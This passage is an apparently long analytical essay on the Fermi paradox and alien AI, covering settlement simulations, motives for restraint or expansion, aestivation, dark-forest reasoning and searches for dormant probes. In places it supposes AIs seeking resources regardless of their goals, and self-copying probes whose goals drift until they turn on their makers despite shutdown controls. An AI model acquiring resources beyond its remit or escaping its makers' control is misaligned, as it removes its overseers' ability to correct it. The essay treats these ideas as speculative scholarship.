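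Landis's model treats stars as fixed, but they move. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, simulated probes among stars that drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, as those near the Sun do. A colony with nothing in range can wait until a suitable star comes closer. The fastest stars, at around 100 kilometres per second, would carry settlements across the galaxy within 300 million years, however slow the probes were. If every star were suitable, settlement would take longer than the galaxy's age only if probes had a range of less than 0.07 light years. A model with fixed stars therefore can't show that large gaps in settlement would last.

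Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues did find another way for us to have been missed. They suppose that only a fraction f of star systems suit the settlers, and call this the Aurora effect, after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson in which a habitable world turns out to be impossible to settle. They also suppose that settlements die. If a settlement lasts for a time T_s on average, and gets an opportunity to launch once every T_l, then deaths and new settlements balance when the settled share of suitable systems is

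X = 1 − T_l / T_s

Settlements that last a million years and can launch every 500,000 years would occupy half of the suitable systems. If settlements usually die out before they can launch, the occupied share is zero.

With f at 3% and a lifetime of a million years, the chance that a system like ours had no settlers for at least the last million years was about 10%. The chance was 89% in one simulation where clusters of a few dozen systems kept resettling each other, with large empty regions around them. The simulations could test no further than a million years, and the paper points out that much older settlers on Earth might have left no trace we would recognise. Hart's Fact A could therefore be true even in a galaxy with many spacefaring civilisations.

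These results depend on assumptions that suit living settlers much better than machines. Kipping says that the Aurora effect is "plausibly muted for machine replication", since a probe needs metal and energy rather than breathable air. In the model, hops can link nearly all suitable systems once f × ρ × d³ reaches about 0.88, where f is the fraction of systems that are suitable, ρ is 0.0023 stars per cubic light year and d is the range in light years. Settlers who can use 3% of systems therefore need a range of 23 light years, while machines that can use any system need only 7.3.

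Societal collapse also threatens machines less, because they can shut down for a while or rebuild themselves from a backup. If an outpost could make a probe every 1,000 years and lasted for 100,000, X would be about 99%, ignoring travel time. The chance that a usable system stayed unsettled for a million years would be practically zero. Landis's argument about drifting cultures applies better to machines, because AIs that rewrite themselves many light years apart could develop different goals. Machines also have limited range and wear out, but the motion of the stars would help them spread, as it would other slow travellers.

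### A ceiling not far above us

Corbet offers a more general reason for AI to stay confined. Under his "mundanity" proposal, technology levels off for everybody, with no further leap as large as electricity, and the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations near this limit. He suggests about 100,000, a deliberately rough middle value. As signs that progress is slowing, he cites findings that new papers and patents are less disruptive than older ones, slower gains in computer chips, and the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. He doubts that AI will change this, arguing that runaway improvement may never happen and that, if it did, it would affect the virtual world far more than the physical one.

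Superintelligence would be possible on this view, but it would face the same physical limits as everyone else, such as the amount of energy in uranium. A slow probe doesn't need to exceed those limits. Corbet himself says that reaching the nearest stars may be possible with technology close to ours, and mentions designs for a fusion rocket that would travel at 12% of the speed of light and a laser-driven sail that would travel at 20%. We mainly lack a factory that can copy itself. Building one is a problem of design and organisation, where greater intelligence should help most. A limit on technology that ruled out such a factory would have to be only slightly above our current level.

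Corbet therefore also relies on motives. In his account, civilisations fear that their probes will turn on them, and they get bored because each new neighbour they meet has reached the same plateau. He concedes that this may be the weakest part of his argument, since it requires either enough neighbours to make exploration dull or a universal reluctance to send self-copying probes.

Boredom doesn't explain why nobody has visited us. If every civilisation explored until it had met ten others, the average place in the galaxy would lie inside the explored regions of ten civilisations, and we should expect visits from several of them. Corbet suggests, more plausibly, that civilisations find each other by radio before they build probes. But if the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, each would have only about one neighbour within 650 light years, the range he quotes for a planet that transmits as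 the Earth does. Finding one neighbour seems unlikely to satisfy a civilisation's curiosity.

### Stopped by physics, or short of factories?

An AI could also be confined because it has no mines, foundries or rockets. Ellery argues that AI based on language models suits the human social world but lacks contact with the physical one. A superintelligence of that kind might write brilliant software for years but still depend on its makers for every spare part.

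An AI that cannot travel between the stars seems unlikely to stay that way for long on a galactic timescale. Freitas's 500-tonne machine would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. At that rate, one machine would still grow into a billion tonnes of industry after 21 doublings, which would take 10,500 years. If each doubling took 100,000 years, the same growth would take about two million years. Ellery reports an estimate that a civilisation develops interstellar flight a few hundred to a few thousand years after radio, and thinks self-copying machines could come sooner. Companies on Earth have already announced plans for data centres in orbit and factories on the Moon, although Ivliev rightly treats these as ambitions, not proof that the engineering will work.

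A delay of this length does almost nothing to explain the silence. If civilisations have appeared at a steady rate for ten billion years, and every AI needs a million years to build its first interstellar probe, only the most recent 0.01% of AIs are still waiting. Delay alone would lower s, the share of AIs that spread, from 0.1 to 0.006 only if every AI waited 9.4 billion years.

An AI without factories may run out of parts and die, but then it belongs with the civilisations that perish along with their machines. If its makers refuse to give it factories, their decision confines it, and they would have to keep to that decision for as long as they and the AI both lasted.

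A physical limit on interstellar travel would be permanent and would apply to every civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that there may be an unknown limit on what machines can automate, how fast large objects can travel or how long they can keep working, although they know of no theoretical reason for one. The most plausible limit is a combination of computers that fail within a few centuries and chips that only a planet-sized economy can make. We have no direct evidence for or against this, because nobody has built a factory that can make all its own parts, even on Earth.

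## AI that chooses to stay home, hide or wait

An AI that could cross interstellar space might choose not to, or might cross it and hide. Like a limit on travel, such a choice could explain the silence only if nearly all AIs made it, or at least 994 of every 1,000 in the earlier example. People have suggested that AIs have no urge to spread, have better things to do at home, are waiting for a colder universe, fear one another, or are kept in check by an older power.

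### A thousand separate decisions

Hart had objected that explanations of this kind need every civilisation to make the same choice. In 2014, the astronomer Jason Wright and three colleagues used the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that all members of all alien civilisations behave alike. Their paper was the first from the project behind Griffith and colleagues' infrared survey.

If 1,000 AIs decide independently and each has a 99% chance of showing restraint, the chance that they all do is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%.

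| Chance that one AI shows restraint | All of 10 do | All of 100 do | All of 1,000 do | All of 10,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The decision also has to last. An AI with a one in a million chance of changing its policy in any thousand years has a 63% chance of changing it within a billion years. For 994 of 1,000 AIs to stay at home that long, each one's chance of changing its policy would have to be about six in a billion per thousand years.

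These figures assume that the AIs decide independently. If the same reason led every AI to stay home, hide or wait, a thousand such decisions would be no harder to explain than one, as with a shared obstacle to building AI. A good explanation based on restraint therefore needs such a reason.

### No urge to spread

In Scientific American, Rees and Livio traced the urge to expand to natural selection, which they expect will not act on machines. That would remove one cause of expansion but leave others. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources, even if it has no desire for territory, because matter, energy and computing power make most goals easier to reach. Even the quiet, contemplative life that Rees and Livio imagine would take computing power, and an AI with the energy of a second star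 could do about twice as much thinking.

Two of their other conclusions also weaken the case. They expect machines to leave their home planet, perhaps because very large objects are easier to build in zero gravity. They also say that we won't be able to understand the motives of such minds, which makes it hard to be confident that those motives exclude expansion.

Walton disputes the premise that machines escape natural selection. Selection needs only variation, a way for copies to inherit it, and something that favours some variants over others. He points out that AI software already meets these conditions, since developers produce new versions and keep the ones they prefer. Once copies spread between the stars, a small advantage would be enough for one variant to dominate. If one copy in a million belonged to a variant that left 1% more descendants per generation than the rest, that variant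 would outnumber the others by more than 400 to 1 after 2,000 generations. Walton concludes that an AI determined not to evolve would have to avoid expanding altogether.

But selection can't act on a single AI that has never copied itself, so Walton's argument shows that expansion is hard to stop once it has begun, but is much weaker evidence that it will begin. An expanding AI could also slow its own evolution by checking each copy's goals against several stored copies of the original goals, while letting the copy choose new tools for new surroundings. Walton's argument is stronger where several AIs already compete for the energy of one star, because one that sends probes elsewhere gains an advantage over the others.

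Vallstrom also expects AIs to evolve but draws the opposite conclusion. He explains morality as an adaptation to problems of cooperation, and argues that evolving AIs will face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. He adds that extra resources bring diminishing benefits, so there may be no incentive to colonise entire galaxies.

Cooperation gives an AI a reason not to take what belongs to others, but an AI that always treated its neighbours fairly could still settle every empty star system within reach.

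Diminishing returns are a better reason to stay home, but they would keep an AI there only if a second star were worth practically nothing to it, or if expansion had some other large drawback. Suppose an AI values every doubling of its resources equally, so that going from one star to two is worth as much as going from 150 billion stars to 300 billion. In less than a trillionth of a second, a star like the Sun gives off enough energy to launch the slow ten-kilogram probe, including its braking fuel. The AI would give up almost nothing for a chance to double its resources.

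Vallstrom also points out that colonisation can't stay exponential, because every colonist takes up space. An AI that used all the light of one star and increased its energy use by 1% a year would need 60 million stars after 1,800 years. At 0.0023 stars per cubic light year, the density in the Aurora simulations, a sphere 1,800 light years in radius contains about 56 million, so even ships travelling at the speed of light couldn't keep up. Any AI must therefore learn to live without exponential growth, and it could do so at home. This removes one motive for expansion, although an AI that had stopped growing might still prefer a galaxy to a star.

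Ivliev describes a related 2009 proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that civilisations collapse if they expand too quickly, and that the survivors expand slowly or not at all. Slow expansion does little to explain the silence. Even if a civilisation's colonies doubled only once every ten million years, they would outnumber the galaxy's stars after 39 doublings, or 390 million years.

### Projects a rational AI might drop

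The astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed in May 2026, in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, that AI makes civilisations too rational to expand. According to Ivliev, Popov argues that civilisations will increasingly leave their most complex decisions to AI. If their main motives for spreading across the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would find expansion unattractive. Ivliev finds an early version of this idea in a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who thought that the technology needed for space travel might change people's reasons for going.

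Our own history provides some support for this. Cold War prestige was a major motive for the Apollo landings, which stopped in 1972, soon after the United States had won the race. Popov's proposal also gives many civilisations the same reason for restraint. But a rational AI is one that pursues its goals well, whatever they are. Ivliev also replies that an AI that rejects an empire may still want a backup.

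Advanced civilisations might not need to travel for science or goods either. Naudé cites Michael Lampton's 2013 suggestion that they could explore the galaxy by remote sensing and make whatever they wanted at home.

Telescopes could do much of this work. An array of visible-light telescopes would have to be about 58 million kilometres wide, roughly the distance from the Sun to Mercury, to distinguish objects one metre apart at ten light years. At 1,000 light years, it would have to be almost as wide as the distance from the Sun to Pluto. It would also need an enormous collecting area, because so little light arrives from each square metre of the target. An AI that could surround its star with machines might manage this, but it still couldn't see inside a rock or under a sheet of ice. Telescopes also wouldn't give the AI a backup copy elsewhere in case something happened to its home star.

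### Turning inward

John Smart, who studies the future of technology, proposed in 2012 that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers, and finally into something like a black hole, which takes them out of the visible universe. He calls this the transcension hypothesis, and compares the process to the development of an embryo, which goes through the same main stages in every healthy individual. Civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be developmental failures, and he expects them to be rare.

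The hypothesis therefore proposes a reason for restraint that would apply to every civilisation, and the reason has some basis in physics. A signal moving at the speed of light crosses a ten-centimetre computer in a third of a nanosecond, but takes almost 17 minutes to cross the diameter of the Earth's orbit. A compact mind can think faster because signals take less time to travel between its parts.

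An AI might want energy as well as speed. Naked Science's *Вокруг черных дыр предложили искать «разумы Дайсона»* describes a study, presented at a 2025 workshop, of "Dyson minds", swarms of computers that would run on the energy released around giant black holes. A larger swarm can collect more energy, but information takes longer to travel through it. The study concludes that such a mind would probably be a network of many parts that work in parallel and synchronise only occasionally. Some AIs might choose more energy and others faster communication, so physics doesn't push them all towards density.

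An AI that preferred dense computers could also build one at every star. Ivliev argues that a civilisation with all its computing in one place is exposed to a local disaster, so even a civilisation that used nearly all its resources for computing at home would have reason to send out a few backups.

Nobody knows whether a mind could survive inside a black hole, let alone compute there. If civilisations that enter one cannot return, they leave the rest of the universe to those that stay outside. Smart's argument requires those that stay outside to be extremely rare, because even a few could settle the galaxy. His comparison with embryos is weak evidence that they would be, since embryos develop alike because they inherit similar instructions from common ancestors, and separate civilisations have no common ancestor.

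### Waiting for a colder universe

In *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced civilisations may be aestivating (the summer equivalent of hibernating) until the universe is colder, because they could then do far more computing with the same energy.

Their argument starts from a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer discovered in 1961. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it has a single known value. The disorder that the bit has lost must go somewhere, and normally it goes into the surroundings as heat. The least energy that this takes is

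E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Halving the temperature halves the energy needed to erase a bit.

In most of the universe today, the coldest surroundings available are the cosmic background radiation, at 2.7 K. As the universe expands, the temperature of this radiation will eventually halve about every 12 billion years. It can't fall for ever, because the accelerating expansion creates a horizon around every observer, and that horizon should give off extremely faint heat.

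| When | Background temperature | Least energy to erase a bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.7 K | 3 × 10^-23 J | 4 × 10^22 |
| In about 120 billion years | 0.003 K | 3 × 10^-26 J | 3 × 10^25 |
| In about 1.2 trillion years | 2 × 10^-30 K | 2 × 10^-53 J | 5 × 10^52 |

A joule can erase about 10^30 times as many bits in the last row as in the first. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible, and didn't mind when, would apparently do best to gather its resources, switch itself off and wait. This would apply to every AI with that goal.

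In their *Comment on "The Aestivation Hypothesis for Resolving Fermi's Paradox"*, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel (2019) point out a mistake in this reasoning, which assumes that a computer can put its unwanted disorder only into the cosmic background. That may be true in the distant future, but the universe today contains vast amounts of matter that is much less disordered than it could be. A computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead, using up one bit of order for each bit it erases.

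A memory full of zeros is a simple example of a source of order. A computer can swap each random bit it no longer needs for one of the zeros, so a million zeros let it clear a million bits, whatever the temperature outside. When the zeros run out, the computer needs a new source of order, but a given amount of order can clear as many bits today as it will in a trillion years, so an AI has no need to wait.

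Waiting would be risky even if Bennett and colleagues were wrong. If the amount of computing available per joule doubles every 12 billion years, the AI gains about 1 part in 17 billion for each year it waits. Waiting would not be worthwhile if the yearly risk of losing its whole stockpile were any higher than this, or if the AI had a similarly slight preference for computing sooner.

The sleepers would also have to guard their resources. New civilisations may arise while they sleep, as ours has, and start using the stars the sleepers are saving. To prevent this, the sleepers would need machines near every star they meant to keep, so they would have to spread before they slept. Cosmic expansion is also carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, which is another reason to collect matter early.

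While an AI waits, the stars keep using up hydrogen. Fusion turns only about 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy, so the loss might not matter to an AI that could extract energy from matter in some other way. But an AI that depended on fusion would want to put the stars out, and astronomers see hundreds of billions of them shining normally.

### The dark forest

Fear could also keep AI quiet. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, every civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through a forest at night, who shoots any other hunter he finds. Naudé applies this idea to alien AI. The idea assumes that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, partly because they are so far apart that they can barely communicate. It also assumes that a weak civilisation may suddenly become strong, and self-improving AI is an obvious way for this to happen.

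Naudé presents the reasoning as two simple games. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast a signal. If it does, a nearby civilisation can reply, say nothing or attack. The civilisation gains nothing by replying or saying nothing, but destroying Earth removes a possible future threat, so it attacks. Earth should foresee this and keep quiet. In the second game, the other civilisation already knows about Earth. If it does nothing, Earth may later attack it for the same reason, so it strikes first.

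These results depend on the games' assumptions that contact brings no benefit and that an attack uses no resources, always succeeds and has no witnesses. Naudé notes that a civilisation would be careful about attacking because it might give away its own position. Suppose a neighbour has a 1% chance of eventually destroying you. Attacking it makes sense only if there is less than a 1% chance that the attack will get you destroyed, because it fails or because somebody else sees it.

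Distance makes an attack more likely to fail. A civilisation 100 light years away would hear our broadcast 100 years after we sent it. If it replied with a weapon travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the weapon would take another 1,000 years to arrive. Humans would have had 1,100 years to prepare, and they took only about 45 to get from radio to the electronic computer. Naudé also mentions a quicker weapon, a broadcast containing a destructive computer program, which would arrive only 200 years after our broadcast, but somebody on Earth would have to run it.

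In *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, Reiss and Feng (2025) give another reason for fear. They imagine a civilisation whose ships travel so close to the speed of light that time passes 10,000 times more slowly on board than on planets. A traveller could cross the galaxy in about nine years, but about 87,000 years would pass outside, long enough for a species with stone tools to develop superintelligence. The ships would also be fragile, because at that speed a dust grain of a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of about 200 kilograms of TNT. Reiss and Feng think that vulnerable ships and enemies that could advance so far during one trip give such a civilisation a strong motive to hide. An AI would have less need of these ships, since it could wait out a slow journey.

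If the galaxy were full of hunters, our survival would be surprising. Oxygen has made the Earth's atmosphere look unusual for more than two billion years, and a distant civilisation with good telescopes could have noticed it. A hunter that wanted to eliminate every possible rival would have struck long before humans built radios. Perhaps hunters are too far away, or attack only when they detect technology, but the absence of an attack is harder to explain the more hunters there are.

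Fear can also be a reason to expand. Naudé quotes an argument by Miller and Felton (2017) that even a peaceful species that doesn't want to leave its own system should colonise its neighbourhood in self-defence, in case an aggressive species gets there first. According to Naked Science, some Dyson minds might disguise their heat as a natural process, while others might display their strength to frighten off rivals. Naudé also warns that the whole argument may reflect human biases, and cites a suggestion that AIs might find it better to collaborate with one another or to avoid others entirely.

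An AI's own colonies pose a more convincing danger. Colonies many light years apart could develop different goals, and each would have the original AI's technology and know its location. Any AI could work this out, so the danger could give them all the same reason to stay home, as an explanation based on restraint requires. It could also deter an AI even if launching probes took few resources. But the AI could reduce the danger without staying home by sending probes that can't copy or rewrite themselves.

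### Shared reasoning and enforced rules

Superintelligences might all reach the same conclusion about expansion, just as mathematicians on different planets would find the same prime numbers. Each would also realise that others in its position were reasoning the same way, so it might choose the policy it would want all of them to follow. If universal expansion would lead to war and universal restraint would avoid it, they might all choose restraint without communicating.

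AIs that agree about logic and physics may still have different goals. One might value an untouched galaxy and another a galaxy full of art, and better reasoning wouldn't settle the disagreement. They might also converge on expansion, since Omohundro argues that AIs with very different goals will all want resources. AIs that wanted to avoid a war could divide the galaxy between them instead of leaving it empty.

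In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations have set aside our part of the galaxy as a wilderness area or zoo and avoid contact with us. Ivliev notes that the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already wondered whether more advanced civilisations thought humanity was not yet ready to meet them. A voluntary agreement to leave us alone would fail if one member broke it, but a single powerful AI that arose early could force thousands of later ones to comply, whether or not they agreed.

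This would be easiest for the first AI if it could occupy the galaxy before anyone else appeared. Suppose that 10,000 civilisations arise at random over ten billion years, an average of one every million years. Machines moving at nearly the speed of light could spread across the galaxy in about 100,000 years, with a 90% chance that no other civilisation arose in that time. If they took four million years, as in Tipler's faster case, the chance would be only 2%. With 100 civilisations instead of 10,000, the chance would be 96% even at the slower speed. The first AI might also be able to control civilisations that arose while it was spreading, because of its long head start.

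A common rule is harder to establish without a dominant power. In *The Galactic Club or Galactic Cliques?* (2017), Forgan modelled civilisations that form groups with those they can influence. For most of the parameter values he tried, the galaxy contained several separate groups, and each could make its own rules. A single group formed only if civilisations were fairly numerous, arose no more than a few million years apart and lasted several million years on average. Machine civilisations might well last that long.

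Either kind of enforcement requires at least one AI to have spread across the galaxy, so the silence would depend on our failure to notice it. An AI that polices the galaxy needs equipment near any star whose inhabitants might launch a probe. The equipment would have to act on its own, because a message from the far side of the galaxy could take 100,000 years to reach the centre of command. In the formula E = N × a × s × v, this explanation therefore requires v to be small as well as s.

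Fear of a more powerful observer might restrain an AI even without monitoring equipment at every star. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that there may be a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scales. It could include older superintelligences, or beings who are running our world as a simulation. Bostrom writes mainly about the AI that humans may build, and he thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to make it a good cosmic citizen. If so, the same reasons would apply to a new AI anywhere else. An AI that was unsure whether an older power existed might hold back in case it did.

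How much it would hold back depends on how much it has to gain. Let h be the probability that a host would destroy an AI for expanding, L the value of what the AI already has, and G the extra value of expanding safely. The AI should stay at home if

h × L > (1 − h) × G

If the rest of the galaxy would add a tenth to what the AI has, it should stay at home once h is above about 9%. If expansion would add ten times what it has, it should stay only once h is above about 91%. Fear of a host would therefore be most likely to keep an AI at home if it has steeply diminishing returns, as Vallstrom describes.

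This explanation works only if the host also disapproves of expansion, and nobody knows whether it would. It might prefer new AIs to leave other stars alone, or it might want them to settle empty systems and protect any life they found. Without clear instructions, each AI would have to guess, and the explanation fails unless nearly all of them conclude that expansion is forbidden.

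## AI that is present but undetected

Perhaps AI has spread and we haven't noticed it. This explanation makes v small in the formula E = N × a × s × v. In the earlier example, v has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.03. Garrett argues that civilisations soon move on to technology that our instruments can't detect. Ivliev argues that machines would expand by sending small, mostly dormant probes, though he doubts that any have reached us.

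### Garrett's detection window

*Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) replaces the Drake equation's L, the length of time a civilisation sends out signals, with a detection window, the period during which our instruments could detect its kind of technology. The civilisation may survive after its window closes. Sagan suggested in 1973 that we might be unable to detect a civilisation 1,000 years ahead of us. Garrett replaces that fixed figure with one that depends on how fast technology improves.

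Let K be the level of a civilisation's technology, and suppose that it grows exponentially from a starting level K₀ at a rate α, so that K = K₀e^(αt) after t years. Below some level Kmin, its signals are too weak for us to pick up. Above some level Kmax, it relies on physics that we don't know. It reaches Kmin after (1/α) ln(Kmin/K₀) years and Kmax after (1/α) ln(Kmax/K₀) years. Subtracting the first time from the second removes K₀ and gives the length of the window:

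τ = (1/α) ln(Kmax / Kmin)

If technology doubles every T years, α is ln 2 / T, and the window is T multiplied by the number of doublings between Kmin and Kmax. Garrett assumes that a technology improves by a factor of a million between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. That is about 20 doublings, so the window lasts about 20T years.

| Technology doubles every | α (per year) | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the galaxy |
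|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.007 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.03 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year or less (superintelligence) | 0.7 or more | 20 years or less | 0.2 or fewer |

The last column uses the same birth rate as Garrett's earlier work on AI as a destroyer of civilisations, one new civilisation every century.

The factor of a million is a guess, but even a factor of a million billion would make the window only two and a half times as long. The doubling time matters much more, and the evidence for it is thin. Garrett takes the first two values from the inventor Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled every century until about 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. He bases the five-year figure loosely on computer chips and AI models, which have improved faster than that. But nobody has a unit for measuring a whole civilisation's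 technology, so it is hard to say what has doubled.

Garrett accepts that progress in any single technology eventually levels off. He treats overall progress as the sum of many such curves, each taking over from the last, and expects AI to speed up all of them.

The number of civilisations we could detect depends on how long they stay detectable on average, and a few slow civilisations can raise that average greatly. Suppose that 99% of civilisations are detectable for 20 years, while 1% stop growing at a detectable level and stay there for a million years. The average is then about 10,000 years, and the galaxy contains about 100 detectable civilisations, instead of the 0.2 it would contain if all of them were detectable for only 20 years. Garrett notes that searches will tend to find civilisations that grow slowly, and that some civilisations may choose to stop growing. His explanation works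 only if hardly any of them stay at a detectable level for long.

### Does advanced technology become invisible?

Garrett's best evidence is the Earth's shift to many weak radio transmitters, which makes us harder to find with the usual kind of search. But he also cites simulations in which an advanced civilisation could still detect the combined signals from phone networks and radar. The Earth therefore remains visible by radio, more than a century after the first transmitters, to anyone with a good enough telescope and the right software. His evidence supports a short period of detectability for the usual kind of search, but not for every kind.

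Waste heat is a bigger problem for the idea. Garrett grants that it would be detectable whatever technology produced it, and that structures around stars could last for millions of years. Fast growth might even make a civilisation easier to see. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts. A civilisation that started at that level and doubled its energy use every year would match the Sun's whole output in about 44 years. To stay hidden, a civilisation would have to improve its technology without using much more energy, or get rid of its heat in some way that we would miss.

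At Garrett's birth rate, 100 million civilisations have arisen over the galaxy's history. On this account, all of them may still exist, which would be one for every 3,000 stars. At the density of stars in the Aurora simulations, a sphere 68 light years in radius would contain one of them on average. The strictest limit on Dyson spheres is one star in 100,000. If that limit held throughout the galaxy, at most 3% of these civilisations could have enclosed a star, unless their spheres were too cold for the surveys to detect.

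Any of the 100 million civilisations could also have sent probes here. An AI might send messages by a means we haven't discovered, but its probes would still be made of matter and need energy. The detection window is therefore a good explanation for the failure of radio searches, but a poor one for the apparent absence of probes.

Garrett mentions two more ways a civilisation could remain visible. An advanced AI might build stronger radio beacons instead of abandoning them, which would lengthen the period in which the civilisation could be detected. Its makers might also have left automatic beacons that run for thousands of years, although he thinks we might expect to have detected those already. That expectation seems too strong, given how little of the radio search is complete.

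### Ivliev's quiet expansion

Ivliev's argument begins with a threshold, which he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilisation crosses it when it can maintain and extend its industry away from its home planet with little help from living beings. It needs six things:

- AI that can plan and run long projects in space
- robots that can build and repair
- ways to turn local ice, metal and rock into supplies
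- factories in space for at least some critical parts
- computers that can run for centuries
- launchers that can send probes to nearby stars with a fair chance of arrival.

This is far less than the power to enclose a star. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it.

Beyond the threshold, he thinks, a civilisation would have good reason to keep backups around other stars. He puts the condition as

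pV > c

Here p is the chance, in each billion years, of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place. V is the value that the civilisation puts on its survival and its knowledge, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy. (V has to be in the same units as c for the comparison to make sense.)

The programme would take very little energy. Ivliev imagines launching one ten-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for every star within about 100 light years. Even with braking fuel and losses at launch, this would use about 4 ten-billionths of a Type I civilisation's energy over that time. Even if the civilisation values its survival only as much as everything else it could do with its energy in those 10,000 years, the programme is worthwhile if the chance of needing the backups is more than about 4 in 10 billion.

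But the condition leaves out the danger from the probes themselves. Let q be the chance that a backup works when the civilisation needs it, and r the chance that the probes end up destroying the civilisation, perhaps because their goals have changed. The condition becomes

pqV > c + rV

Since c is so small, this is nearly the same as pq > r. The backups have to be more likely to save the civilisation than to destroy it, however little they cost. Ivliev wants to keep r low by limiting how often probes can copy themselves, checking them locally and keeping the power to shut them down. A shutdown order from home could take 100,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy, so keeping r low would depend mostly on the local checks.

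Insurance also stops being a reason to expand long before a civilisation fills the galaxy. If each backup has an even chance of surviving, the chance that 20 all fail is about one in a million. A civilisation that wanted only to survive could stop at 20 nearby stars and never come near us. Ivliev's other motives, such as studying living planets and preserving their biology, are much better reasons to visit Earth.

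Ivliev also uses these motives to answer Popov's argument that a rational AI would not expand for prestige or romance. He agrees, but says that an AI that wants to preserve knowledge or observe rare forms of life may rationally send archives and observatories. He adds that civilisations need not share values, and that a single one with such goals could seed a large region. This is a good answer to the claim that no rational AI would expand, but it doesn't establish that many would, or that those that did would go very far.

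### How long quiet expansion would take

Ivliev estimates that one civilisation could fill the region within its reach in about ten million years, the time a straight flight across the galaxy would take at 1% of the speed of light. In his example, each successful probe builds two or three more from local material, producing between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

Ivliev expects the probes to hibernate for long periods, which would lengthen the crossing if they did so between hops. With hops of five light years, as in Tipler's scheme, stops of 10,000 years would raise the crossing time to 210 million years. If the average stop lasted more than about 500,000 years, the crossing would take over ten billion years. The probes can therefore hibernate for very long periods only after they have sent out their successors.

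### What the absence of probes tells us

Ivliev concludes that old civilisations with this kind of industry probably never arose close enough to reach us. If they had, he says, we should expect to find quiet artefacts in or near the Solar System, so their absence is informative whether expansion is loud or quiet. But he also predicts that the artefacts would be so small and inactive that they would be very hard to find. These claims conflict, because failing to see something we would probably have missed is very weak evidence that it isn't there.

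Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how weak. Suppose that a place is equally likely to contain a probe or not, and that we have searched a fraction f of it closely enough to see one. Before the search, there was a 0.5 chance that the place was empty and a 0.5 × (1 − f) chance that it held a probe we would miss. Having found nothing, we should put the chance that it is empty at

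0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − f)) = 1 / (2 − f)

They considered probes one to ten metres across and estimated f for several places.

| Place | Share searched closely enough | Chance that it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70–100% | 77–100% |
| Moon | 50% or less | 67% or less |
| Mars | 10% or less | 53% or less |
| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt and Earth–Moon Lagrange points | 0.1% or less | 50.03% or less |

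(The Kuiper belt is a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. The Lagrange points are places where a small object can keep pace with the Earth and Moon.)

The figure for the Moon dates from early in the mission of NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, which can photograph the surface at a resolution of half a metre. Ellery now thinks that maps of the Earth and Moon are good enough to rule out artefacts on the surface, though not buried ones. That seems too confident, because a photograph can rule out only what somebody has looked for and would recognise. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu point out that a ten-metre satellite would look much like a ten-metre boulder.

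Software may help search for alien artefacts. Ellery describes a trial in which four programs picked out human hardware in pictures of four known sites, including the Apollo 12 and Apollo 17 landing sites. Another program found the Apollo 15 lander. These trials show that the method can work, but they covered far less than the whole Moon. Automated searches also make mistakes, and one suggested that parts of Mars might be artificial.

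Ivliev's probe would be even harder to spot. Ten kilograms of material as dense as water would make a ball 27 centimetres across, which is smaller than one pixel in the orbiter's images. For such a probe, f is practically zero on the Moon too, so the chance that the Moon is empty stays at 50%.

A probe might also have arrived too long ago for us to find it. Ellery reports that small impacts destroy or bury objects on the lunar surface within 40 to 80 million years on average, although some materials may last for 300 million. If one probe landed at a random time in the past 4.5 billion years and its remains lasted 80 million, even a perfect survey of the surface would have less than a 2% chance of finding them.

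### Where a probe could wait

Orbits avoid this problem, but not all of them suit a dormant probe. Sunlight would gradually push an object a few metres wide out of the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, so it would need a working engine to stay there. Ellery says that orbits that keep pace with the Earth around the Sun are stable for less than a million years. The asteroid belt is a much better hiding place, since its population of asteroids has been fairly steady for about four billion years and it offers plenty of raw material. It is also among the places we have searched least.

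*Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources* (2020) lists many other places where people have proposed to look, from the outer edge of the Solar System to the Earth's upper atmosphere. It adds that nobody knows how likely any of these searches is to succeed, because that depends on how many technological species the galaxy contains.

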